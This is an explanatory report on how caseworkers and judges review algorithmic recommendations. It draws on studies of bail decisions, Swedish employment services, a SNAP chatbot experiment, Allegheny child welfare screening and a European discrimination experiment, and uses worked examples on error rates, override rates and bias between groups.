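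Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random. The best 10 percent beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

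Caseworkers often have several aims at once, whereas the law tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The closest equivalent study of caseworkers, *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022. An algorithm there predicts whether an unemployed person will find work within six months, and recommends that they either search alone or join a programme, such as job coaching or vocational training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the underlying score. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting, and which caseworker they get is more or less random.

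The employment service wanted programme places to go to the people who most needed them. If caseworkers do this well, the people they leave to search alone should find jobs fairly often. Rambjer used the method of Angelova and colleagues to compare the employment rate in that group with the rate expected if the algorithm had chosen a group of the same size. The caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although about 71 percent did better than random allocation.

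The algorithm was not very accurate. By the agency's own figures, it classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification, and the agency replaced it in 2023. Even so, jobseekers whose caseworkers tended to override it more were less likely to have full-time work six months later. Overriding at the average rate, rather than never, reduced full-time employment by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though that sample was less than half the size.

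Caseworkers could have good reasons to depart from a prediction. For example, a person with poor prospects might gain nothing from the available course. Rambjer could examine some of the reasons because caseworkers had to record one whenever they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance and let the person search alone. The table shows how often these people had found full-time work after six months, relative to an estimated average of 55.6 percent for all jobseekers.

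| Recorded reason for the override | Jobseekers | Employment rate compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Already works to some degree, or starts a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Caseworker considers their chances good | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already gets help from an organisation funded by employer and union | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on the board of a company, so is not eligible | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
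| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

The average is an imperfect comparison because most people in the table had been out of work for at least six months, but the differences are large. When someone says she starts a job next month, the caseworker gains a fact that the software lacked and that nearly settles whether she will soon be working. A refusal to take part is also new information, but people who refused rarely found work. The overrides for company board members followed an eligibility rule, so the board members' low employment rate does not make those decisions mistakes.

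### An experiment with known answers

Eligibility questions, unlike predictions, usually have a correct answer. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *LLMs in social services* to test how people respond to a chatbot's advice on SNAP food assistance. Their 125 participants worked for non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits, and had about four years' experience on average. Unlike agency caseworkers, they did not decide applications and had to know a little about many programmes.

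Each participant answered 45 multiple-choice questions based on mistakes that auditors had found in real SNAP cases. Experts had checked the answers. A control group of 31 people worked without suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question. The researchers decided in advance what share of the suggestions would be correct, from 53 to 100 percent depending on the group.

The control group, which worked without a chatbot, answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. People who saw the most accurate chatbot suggestions, at least 96 percent of which were correct, answered 76 percent correctly. Those who saw the least accurate, 53 to 73 percent of which were correct, answered 57 percent correctly. Even a poor chatbot helped on average, mainly because the questions were hard for people working alone.

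Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions using 35 questions that some participants had seen with a wrong suggestion. Accuracy on these questions was 38 percent without a suggestion. A correct suggestion raised it to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75 percent without a suggestion to about 30 percent with a wrong one. Many of the people who followed a wrong suggestion would therefore have known the answer without it.

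Correct suggestions raised accuracy on the easy questions by only 10 percentage points, from 75 to 85 percent. Based on these figures, a chatbot would have to be right about four times in five to avoid lowering staff accuracy on questions they can mostly answer themselves. This estimate is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but an agency that tested a chatbot only on hard cases could reach the wrong conclusion.

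Participants could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They reported following roughly 70 percent of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. They also ignored much correct advice. When every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly.

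The experiment was artificial in some ways. Participants were asked not to look anything up, so they could not check a suggestion against the policy manual. More than a third also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. A caseworker with the rules and the applicant's documents at hand might catch more errors, but she might not open them if the suggestion looks plausible.

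### Why errors get through

Automation bias is the usual explanation for errors like these. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two forms of it in their review of earlier research. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker at the fictitious agency would make this error if she followed the software's advice to deny the mother's application even though the childminder's receipts were in the file. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, the caseworker might approve an application without noticing a second payslip because the software recommended approval.

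Research links automation bias to complex tasks and to time pressure, which is more likely when an agency measures performance by the number of cases closed. A person's experience and confidence in their own judgement also matter. Gosciak and colleagues suspect that their participants lacked the confidence to overrule the chatbot even when they would have found the right answer alone. Caseworkers may also show selective adherence, accepting advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group of people.

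Following a recommendation can also be safer for the person who signs the decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could share the blame. A caseworker might likewise expect to share the blame for a mistake if she followed the software, but to bear it alone if she overrode it. Some studies have found that people show less automation bias when they must account for their decisions to others.

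People can also reject useful advice after seeing the software fail, a tendency called algorithm aversion that becomes stronger when the same failure recurs. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where there is a fact to discover, such as diagnosing a fault in a machine, and algorithm aversion in predictions of human behaviour. The Douglas County teams and the participants in the chatbot experiment fit this pattern. If the pattern holds generally, caseworkers who check eligibility are more at risk of accepting too many recommendations than of rejecting too many. But the two groups could also have responded differently because the Douglas County teams discussed the case before they saw the score.

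Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. A caseworker at the fictitious agency now sees slightly more than one wrong denial a day. If the agency improved the software until only 60 of the 3,000 recommended denials were wrong, she would see one about every eight working days, after about 50 correct ones. People rely more on a system they have seen perform well, so she may also pay less attention as errors become rarer.

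Finally, a reviewer needs information that the software did not use or used incorrectly. Allegheny's caseworkers had heard the telephone call and could open the correct records, and the Swedish caseworkers could ask about a new job. Suppose instead that the mother forgot to attach the childminder's receipts and the caseworker sees only the form and the matched tax record. The caseworker will reach the software's answer however carefully she reads them. She could find the mistake only by asking the mother whether she pays for childcare.

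Extra information alone is not enough for reviewers to notice when a recommendation is wrong. Nearly all the bail judges had information the algorithm lacked, but most used it badly.

### Hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer separates wrong recommendations from right ones. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right ones that she overrides. A perfect reviewer has a hit rate of 100 percent and a false-alarm rate of zero. A reviewer who overrides recommendations at random has the same rate for both, however many she overrides.

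Of the 3,000 recommended denials at the fictitious agency, 600 are wrong and 2,400 are right. If its caseworkers have a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, they reverse 300 wrong denials and 120 correct ones. The agency then pays the allowance to 120 people who are not eligible, but total errors fall by 180.

Now suppose the software improves and only 60 of the 3,000 denials are wrong. If the caseworkers reverse wrong and correct denials at the same rates as before, they reverse 30 wrong denials and 147 correct ones (5 percent of 2,940), so their review now adds a net 117 errors.

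| | 600 of 3,000 denials wrong | 60 of 3,000 denials wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials reversed (50 percent) | 300 | 30 |
| Right denials reversed (5 percent) | 120 | 147 |
| Total overrides | 420 | 177 |
| Share of overrides that are corrective | 71 percent | 17 percent |
| Change in total errors | 180 fewer | 117 more |

The caseworkers have become no less skilled. There are simply fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil. In general, review reduces the total number of errors only if

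*hit rate × wrong recommendations > false-alarm rate × right recommendations.*

If caseworkers reverse 50 percent of wrong denials and 5 percent of correct ones, they fix as many errors as they add when about 273 of the 3,000 denials are wrong, or one in eleven. If only 60 are wrong, caseworkers would have to cut the share of correct denials they reverse to about 1 percent to avoid adding more errors than they fix. These rates might change in practice. If caseworkers relax as the software improves, they will probably reverse fewer denials of both kinds.

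The calculation treats a wrong denial and a wrong approval as equally bad, which an agency may dispute. In the second case, review prevents 30 wrong denials but causes 147 wrong approvals, so it is worthwhile if the agency considers a wrong denial at least five times as bad as a wrong approval. The agency has to make this judgement itself, because caseworkers left to decide would each apply a different weight.

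The Allegheny figures can be roughly converted to hit and false-alarm rates. Caseworkers closed 43 percent of the reports that were labelled mandatory by mistake, which is their hit rate. They closed 34 percent of all labelled reports, so their false-alarm rate, the share of correctly labelled reports they closed, must have been somewhat lower than 34 percent. Because the gap between the two rates is small, a benefits reviewer with these rates would reduce errors only if about four in ten or more recommendations were wrong. But this comparison is harsh on the hotline caseworkers, because the label did not take the telephone call into account, and a caseworker who closed a correctly labelled report might well have had a good reason.

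### What an override rate means

Agencies seldom know their hit and false-alarm rates, but they can easily count overrides. A low override rate does not prove that the software is good, as a manager may think, or that the staff approve everything, as a critic may think.

Suppose an agency's software produces 3,000 denials, 60 of them wrong. Caseworkers reverse 54 of the wrong denials and none of the right ones, so their override rate is 1.8 percent. At a second agency, 600 of 3,000 denials are wrong, and caseworkers reverse 54 denials more or less at random. Their override rate is also 1.8 percent, but they correct about 11 wrong denials and reverse about 43 right ones. After review, 6 of the first agency's decisions are wrong, compared with about 632 at the second.

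A reviewer who made no mistakes would override 2 percent of the denials at the first agency and 20 percent at the second. If overrides drop after an update, the software may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its recommendations. A high override rate isn't good evidence of careful review either. In the 2023 working paper, judges who outperformed the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in which individuals they chose.

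Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote, then returned to their earlier habits. Misconduct among defendants hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often had not noticeably improved the judges' decisions.

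An average override rate doesn't show whether caseworkers treat some kinds of recommendation differently from others. The Swedish caseworkers overrode 13.5 percent of all recommendations, but they overrode 9 percent of recommendations to search alone and 54 percent of recommendations for a programme. The overall rate was low mainly because nine out of ten recommendations were for searching alone.

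Records of agreement can mislead because they don't show whether a caseworker followed the tool or reached the same decision independently. A Douglas County team that decided to close a report and then saw a low score had agreed with the tool without following it. A caseworker who glances at a recommendation and clicks "confirm" would leave the same record. To tell the two apart, an agency would have to know what the caseworker thought before she saw the recommendation. It would also have to check some of the recommendations she accepted, because any errors she missed are among them.

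## Does human review reduce bias between groups or add to it?

An average hit rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that half of the fictitious agency's 7,000 eligible applicants were born in the country and half abroad. The software wrongly recommends denial for 300 people in each group. Caseworkers reverse 60 percent of these errors for applicants born in the country, but only 30 percent for those born abroad.

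| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Wrong recommendations to deny | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations that caseworkers reverse | 180 | 90 |
| Wrong denials that remain | 120 | 210 |
| Share of eligible applicants wrongly denied | 3.4 percent | 6.0 percent |

Both groups are better off than if the agency had followed the software. But the software made as many errors in one group as in the other, and after review an eligible applicant born abroad is 1.75 times as likely as one in the other group to lose the allowance by mistake. The totals don't show this difference. They show only that 270 eligible applicants kept the allowance because of review and that the hit rate was 45 percent.

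The caseworkers may not be prejudiced. They could spend the same time on every file and still produce these figures, because they can check a payslip from a familiar local employer in a minute or two, while a foreign bank statement may take most of the 18 minutes they have.

### Three sources of unequal outcomes

Unequal decisions can come from the recommendation, from the caseworker's own judgement, or from unequal use of overrides.

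Overriding recommendations at different rates for different groups can create bias, but it can also remove bias that comes from the software. In the agency's record-matching problem, the software wrongly recommended denial for 15 percent of eligible applicants whose names are spelled differently across registers, and for 6 percent of other eligible applicants. If caseworkers reverse half of these wrong recommendations in both groups, the rates fall to 7.5 and 3 percent. The gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 4.5, but the first group is still two and a half times as likely to be wrongly denied. To bring that group's rate down to 3 percent as well, caseworkers would have to reverse 80 percent of its wrong recommendations.

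*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes several ways a recommendation can become biased. One is the choice of what to predict. An employer who defines a good employee as someone who is rarely late will mark down people who live far from work, who in some cities are disproportionately immigrants. Allegheny County made such a choice when it included the chance of another hotline report in its first scores. It later dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

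Training data can carry a bias between groups as well. In the 1980s a British medical school based a program for sorting applications on its earlier admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so before. If the housing allowance agency trained its next model on its final decisions, the 210 eligible foreign-born applicants it refused would count as examples of ineligible people.

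A caseworker's own judgement is what she would decide without seeing the software's output. If she distrusts foreign payslips, she may refuse people who submit them, whatever the software recommends.

Overrides are unequal when a caseworker treats the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. One form is selective adherence. For example, a caseworker who believes that immigrants often hide income may immediately accept the advice "income exceeds the limit" for an applicant born abroad, but look for the payslip when the applicant was born in the country. Without the software, she might have decided both cases correctly.

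### Different baselines in Allegheny County

Allegheny's hotline caseworkers appear to have offset part of a racial gap in the tool's scores. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the caseworkers' decisions on 35,697 children with the decisions the county would have made by following the tool mechanically. This second analysis, run after the county sent better data, used scores recalculated without the software fault.

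The first three rows below are the researchers' results. The last applies a stricter cut-off to the counts they published.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the tool | 50.5 percent | 42.7 percent | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 50.2 percent | 43.1 percent | 7.1 | 1.16 |
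| Tool alone, all children rated high risk | 67.9 percent | 50.0 percent | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Tool alone, only children with the mandatory label | 32.5 percent | 20.8 percent | 11.7 | 1.56 |

The gap was 7.1 points when caseworkers used the tool, compared with 17.9 for the tool alone. It had already been about 7 points before the county introduced the tool. Officials can use the first comparison to judge whether the county could do without its caseworkers, and the second to judge whether the tool has made decisions more equal. People who cite only one of these comparisons can seem to contradict those who cite the other.

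"Tool alone" is also hypothetical, because the tool only produces scores and someone has to choose the cut-off. The researchers' cut-off would have selected about 59 percent of Black and white children combined for investigation, while caseworkers investigated about 47 percent. A fairer test would use a cut-off that selects as many children as the caseworkers did. The gap would then probably be between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still well above 7.1.

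The stricter of the two cut-offs has a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio, so which one looks more unequal depends on the measure of disparity. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) derives a general version of this result for programmes that serve people in order of rank until the money runs out. As the budget shrinks, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit, even if nobody discriminates within a rank. The model is purely mathematical and does not include caseworkers, but it implies that an agency can report a narrowing gap in a year of cuts while one group's relative chances get worse.

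### Outcomes that researchers see only for some people

Reports about Black and white children may differ in seriousness, so Stapleton and colleagues also compared accuracy, or how well decisions matched the later events the tool tries to predict. The accuracy gap between Black and white children was 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 points for caseworkers who used it, so the caseworkers were more even-handed on this measure too.

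Their figures for overall accuracy were less stable. In the first analysis the tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the caseworkers, but with the new data it was 2 points less accurate. The researchers no longer think the data show which is more accurate. Accuracy is hard to judge partly because the decision affects the outcome. If nobody visits a family, a judge is unlikely to order a child removed, so closing the report tends to look like the correct decision. Caseworkers also have aims that the tool's target leaves out.

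The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs the tool, reads the evidence more favourably. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (April 2024), it concludes that the tool is reducing racial disparities, based on three studies that compare decisions with and without a score. The gap in investigation rates was 32 percent smaller with the tool in one Allegheny study, 46 percent smaller in another, and 50 percent smaller in the field experiment by Grimon and Mills, which the county places in Larimer County, Colorado. The before-and-after figures of Stapleton and colleagues imply a reduction of only 9 percent.

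Method and timing could explain much of this difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found the 46 percent reduction, also tracked the racial gap in reports that the tool does not affect. If that gap had fallen by 2 points while the gap in scored reports fell by 5, they would have attributed a 3-point reduction to the tool. This method removes the effect of department-wide changes, as long as the two gaps would otherwise have moved together. Stapleton and colleagues' data end in 2018, while the county's graph of Rittenhouse and colleagues' results runs to December 2020, when a third version of the tool was in use.

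The extra comparison can change the interpretation of a result. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, whose work is also in the county's summary, found that the county opened 20 percent fewer cases after it introduced the tool. But they found a similar fall among reports that caseworkers had to investigate whatever the score, so something other than the tool may have caused both.

Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals from home from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but the estimate is hard to interpret because it covers only children whom the county had investigated. Suppose a county investigates 1,000 Black children and removes 80, or 8 percent. The next year it investigates 1,600 and again removes 80, so the rate falls to 5 percent. The removal gap with white children may narrow, although the county has removed just as many Black children and investigated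 600 more. Nothing in the summary suggests that this happened in Allegheny, but a removal rate among investigated children cannot rule it out.

Hospital records are a better source because they include children whom nobody investigated. According to the county's summary, the Larimer tool reduced the racial gap in hospital stays for child injuries by 56 percent. Grimon and Mills also found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. They suggest that a low score led caseworkers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If they are right, the software corrected a bias in the caseworkers' judgement, whereas in Allegheny caseworkers offset a disparity in the software. Neither result will necessarily hold at an agency with different staff and a different model.

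### Overseers who knew that the advice was biased

Field studies like these cannot show what caseworkers would do with a deliberately biased tool. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

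The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a play-money loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 92 percent to 85 percent.

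Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. A group of 460 got no advice, 474 saw grades from a fair model, and 477 saw grades from a generic model, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The instructions warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

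The warning had little apparent effect. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

Although weak, this influence changed who was at a disadvantage. Without advice, participants favoured women over men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality, which included a strong preference among both Germans and Italians for applicants of their own nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

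That conclusion seems right for biased recommendations, at least in this setting. Gaudeul and colleagues also write that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic model more often when its advice matched those preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker. The preferences that participants stated beforehand predicted their choices about equally well with fair advice, generic advice and no advice. The advice apparently shifted everyone's choices by a similar amount, whatever their preferences. A recruiter who prefers men and hires a man whom the software also recommends may have ignored the software. Of the three sources of bias, the experiment found biased recommendations and biased personal judgement, but little sign of selective adherence.

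The setting also differs from a benefits office. Participants had no file to check and no rule that made one applicant the right choice. Their pay rose with performance, so they had a reason to accept a discriminatory prediction if it was accurate. In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Only thirteen people volunteered for the interviews, which show what such professionals may think but not how common those views are.

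### Evidence for selective adherence

Older experiments looked for selective adherence more directly. In one, participants judged a teacher after reading a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias.

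A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. Selective adherence may therefore have more to do with advice in general than with computers, in which case an agency would not solve it by replacing the software with a senior colleague's opinion.

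When the same researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They suggested that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after the country's childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. The civil servants might have behaved differently from members of the public even without the scandal.

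In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict criminal defendants' risk. Seeing an algorithm's risk score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The participants had no training or experience in court, so the result shows what can happen but doesn't estimate the effect among professionals.

Albright's earlier work on bail judges in Kentucky examined real decisions. When the software recommended lenient treatment for defendants with a moderate risk score, judges were more likely to override it if the defendant was Black than if a similar defendant was white. Much as in the housing allowance example, the recommendation was the same for both, and the difference arose when judges departed from it. Judges may have known things about the defendants that the researcher could not observe, a common problem in such studies.

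All of these tests predate 2025. They show that equal advice can lead to unequal decisions, but the null result among civil servants is a good reason not to assume that it always does.

### What an agency must record by group

The housing allowance agency could find that 120 wrong denials remained in one group and 210 in the other, and still not know why. Suppose two agencies both have these figures. At both, the software wrongly recommended denial for 300 people in each group, and caseworkers wrote down their own view of the file before they saw the recommendation.

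| Eligible applicants approved, out of 300 in each group | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| First agency, caseworkers' own view | 240 | 240 |
| First agency, final decision | 180 | 90 |
| Second agency, caseworkers' own view | 210 | 120 |
| Second agency, final decision | 180 | 90 |

At the first agency, caseworkers judged both groups equally well on their own. After seeing the recommendation, they changed 60 correct views about applicants born in the country and 150 about applicants born abroad, so the inequality came from how they used the advice. At the second agency, caseworkers changed 30 correct views in each group after seeing the recommendation. The gap of 90 between the groups existed before they saw it and would remain if the agency switched the software off.

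To make this comparison, an agency has to record the recommendation as the caseworker saw it, her final decision and, for a random sample of files, her view before she saw the recommendation. Alternatively, it can hide the recommendation in some randomly chosen cases, as the counties in the field experiments did, and compare decisions made with and without it.

The agency must also establish the right decision in the sampled files. The reviewer should not know what the software recommended, since the recommendation could mislead the reviewer as well as the caseworker. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for signs of bias. This is useful, but the sample must also include cases where the caseworker agreed with the software. In the housing allowance example, a log of overrides would contain the 270 wrong denials that caseworkers reversed and none of the 330 that they let through.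 The agency cannot count on appeals to reveal the missed errors, especially if people born abroad find it harder to appeal.

The sample should also include correct recommendations. If caseworkers approve 60 percent of the ineligible applicants born in the country as well as 60 percent of the eligible ones, they are being lenient towards that group rather than getting better at spotting errors. The agency should therefore calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates separately for each group, and do the same for wrong recommendations to approve.

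Finally, the agency has to know which group each applicant belongs to. It can keep this information in a separate file that caseworkers cannot open and link it to decisions only for the analysis, within legal limits on sensitive data. Caseworkers could still guess someone's origin from a name or a document, so the separate file protects privacy more than it prevents discrimination.

It is hard to tell from a small sample whether hit rates differ between groups. Of the agency's 3,000 recommended denials a month, a random sample of 200 would contain about 40 wrong ones, 20 from each group. With hit rates of 60 and 30 percent, caseworkers would have reversed 12 and 6 of them, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. A sample of 600 would yield about 36 and 18 reversals, which would be much harder to explain by chance. At 18 minutes a file, a second reading of those 600 files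 would take 180 hours, or 6 percent of the caseworkers' monthly time.

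## How should the review of a single case be arranged?

Asking a caseworker to record her own view of a file before she sees the recommendation shows the software's influence and may also change what she decides. If she has already worked out that an applicant is eligible, she can weigh her own reasoning against the advice "income exceeds the limit". If she reads the advice first, she may only look for facts that confirm it.

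### Deciding before the advice appears

Recording a view first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes the reviewer think about a case before she can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using an online nutrition task with 199 participants. Some participants chose an answer before they saw the software's advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, these steps reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the steps that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An agency that introduces such a step should probably expect complaints and results that vary between reviewers.

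An agency should also be careful with evidence from experiments in which online workers do simulated tasks. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, warn that we can learn only a limited amount about social work decisions from such experiments. In many of them, the software has all the information that the person has, whereas a caseworker often knows things that are missing from the database.

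Studies of practitioners suggest that there are drawbacks both to showing reviewers the recommendation from the start and to having them form a view first. Many of the benefits advisers who saw a chatbot's suggestion alongside each question followed incorrect suggestions, while the Douglas County teams, who usually formed an opinion first, explained away scores that contradicted it. Neither study varied the order, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Still, recording a view first seems the better default in an eligibility office, where documents can settle most questions and the greater danger is that nobody opens them. With a risk score, a reviewer who forms a view first may just defend it.

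An agency can limit that danger by requiring the caseworker to explain any difference between her view and the recommendation with a specific fact or rule, such as a missing €300 for a childminder. If she cannot find one, she has reason to doubt both her own view and the recommendation.

Recording caseworkers' views also shows when a score influences them without their noticing. One Allegheny hotline caseworker told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed her recommendation. But while the researchers watched, she changed her recommendation from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. She explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level that triggers the mandatory label.

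Cognitive forcing adds the most time where caseworkers currently check the least. Caseworkers who already read the whole file need perhaps a minute to note a provisional decision and the fact that supports it. Those who rely on the recommendation to skip most of the file would also have to read the rest of it.

If the fictitious agency hid the recommendation only when it was a denial, caseworkers could infer the denial from the blank space on the screen. Suppose it instead hides all 3,000 recommended denials and 2,000 of the 7,000 recommended approvals until the caseworker has entered her view. One extra minute for each of these 5,000 files would take 83 hours a month, or less than 3 percent of the caseworkers' time. Ten extra minutes per file would take 833 hours, or 28 percent.

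### What the screen should show

Once the caseworker has entered her view, she needs enough information to compare it with the recommendation. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine caseworkers and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. The tool showed them either a score or a message that an investigation was mandatory, with no explanation. Although the tool had been in use for about five years, most of them knew very little about the data behind it. The county had told them little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

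Staff tried to work out for themselves what determined the scores. They bet on what a score would be before they ran the tool, and some ran it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. Many of their guesses were right, but they wrongly believed that every additional person in a report raised the score, when additional children lowered it. One supervisor assumed that receiving public assistance counted against a family, although the county had removed welfare records from the model in 2018. Another saw a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing in the file appeared to have changed. Experiences like this led some staff to consider the tool unreliable.

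They wanted several things from a better screen:

- the main factors behind a score, with one caseworker suggesting the top three
- which relatives had contributed to it, and by how much
- a way to remove a factor and see what the score would have been
- some context for scores in the middle of the range, which they generally ignored
- help with explaining a decision to the investigators who had to visit the family and could not see the score.

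Interviews with 13 people show what they wanted, but not whether it would improve their decisions. In some of the experiments that Green cites, explanations increased trust in wrong advice, so the kind of explanation the screen gives probably matters. "High risk because of a long history with services" sounds sensible whether or not the history is relevant. A list of the people whose records count towards the score gives the caseworker something to check. One hotline caseworker described a score that seemed high mainly because it included the child's father. The caseworker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score.

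For the housing allowance, the screen could show each amount, its source, and any deduction the software checked but did not apply. In the mother's case, it might look like this if the programmer had taken "childcare costs" to mean only nursery fees.

| Item | Amount used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | €2,150 | Tax office record, last month |
| Childcare deduction | €0 | No registered nursery on file |
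| Countable income | €2,150 | Limit is €2,000 |
| Known gap | | Tax record does not show changes in the past four weeks |

The second row would alert a caseworker who had just read about a childminder on the application form, whereas a sentence such as "countable income exceeds the limit by €150" would not. From the last row, she can see what the software has no data on and ask the applicant about it.

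Allegheny's worry about manipulation matters less here because the eligibility rules are public and a payslip backs up each amount. An agency has a stronger case for keeping the details of a fraud score from staff, although the Allegheny interviews suggest that secrecy encourages them to experiment.

### Which facts to check against the originals

A caseworker with 18 minutes cannot check every entry against a document, but she can start with those that could reverse the result. Correcting a misspelled street name would not affect the mother's eligibility, but she is only €150 over the limit, so correcting an error of more than €150 in her earnings or deductions could make her eligible.

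The screen could do this calculation and mark the entries that matter. This is a simple version of what the hotline staff asked for, which was to remove a factor and see the new score. The calculation is easier for eligibility rules, because anyone can redo it by hand. With a statistical model, removing one factor may change the score, but this does not show that the factor was wrong or that it causes harm.

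The caseworker has to compare the entry with something that does not come from the same software, such as the original form or a payslip. If a drafted summary lists a partner who does not exist, a decision letter based on that summary will repeat the error, so comparing the two will not reveal it. To check a prison sentence or a change of address, she might need to telephone someone.

The caseworker should also look for facts that are missing from the file. If a working single parent has no childcare deduction, a grandmother may look after the child, or the parent may have left a box empty. An agency could require the caseworker to ask the applicant before any denial that a plausible deduction would reverse.

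### Who may override, and what they must write

In Allegheny, a supervisor who wanted to close a report that had the mandatory label had to write an explanation in an open text box. The tool's designers wanted this step to create friction and make people reflect. It is a kind of cognitive forcing, but it applied only to supervisors who disagreed with the tool.

Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they found it tedious to explain their overrides and doubted that anyone used the explanations. When someone replied, it was often to explain why the score had been right, and some staff stopped sending comments. The two supervisors the researchers observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes. At that pace, even a three-minute explanation makes an override take about 50% longer than an agreement.

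Staff also knew that an analytics team discussed their override rate at monthly meetings. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but they felt that theirs had been too high in some months. Some said they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One said they did not want to be "accused of not using the tool".

#### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies written rules to immigration records and recommends which action an official should consider next. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) complained to the UK regulator about the tool, drawing on documents the Home Office had released after freedom of information requests. The group says officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why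 they accept one, which pushes them towards accepting.

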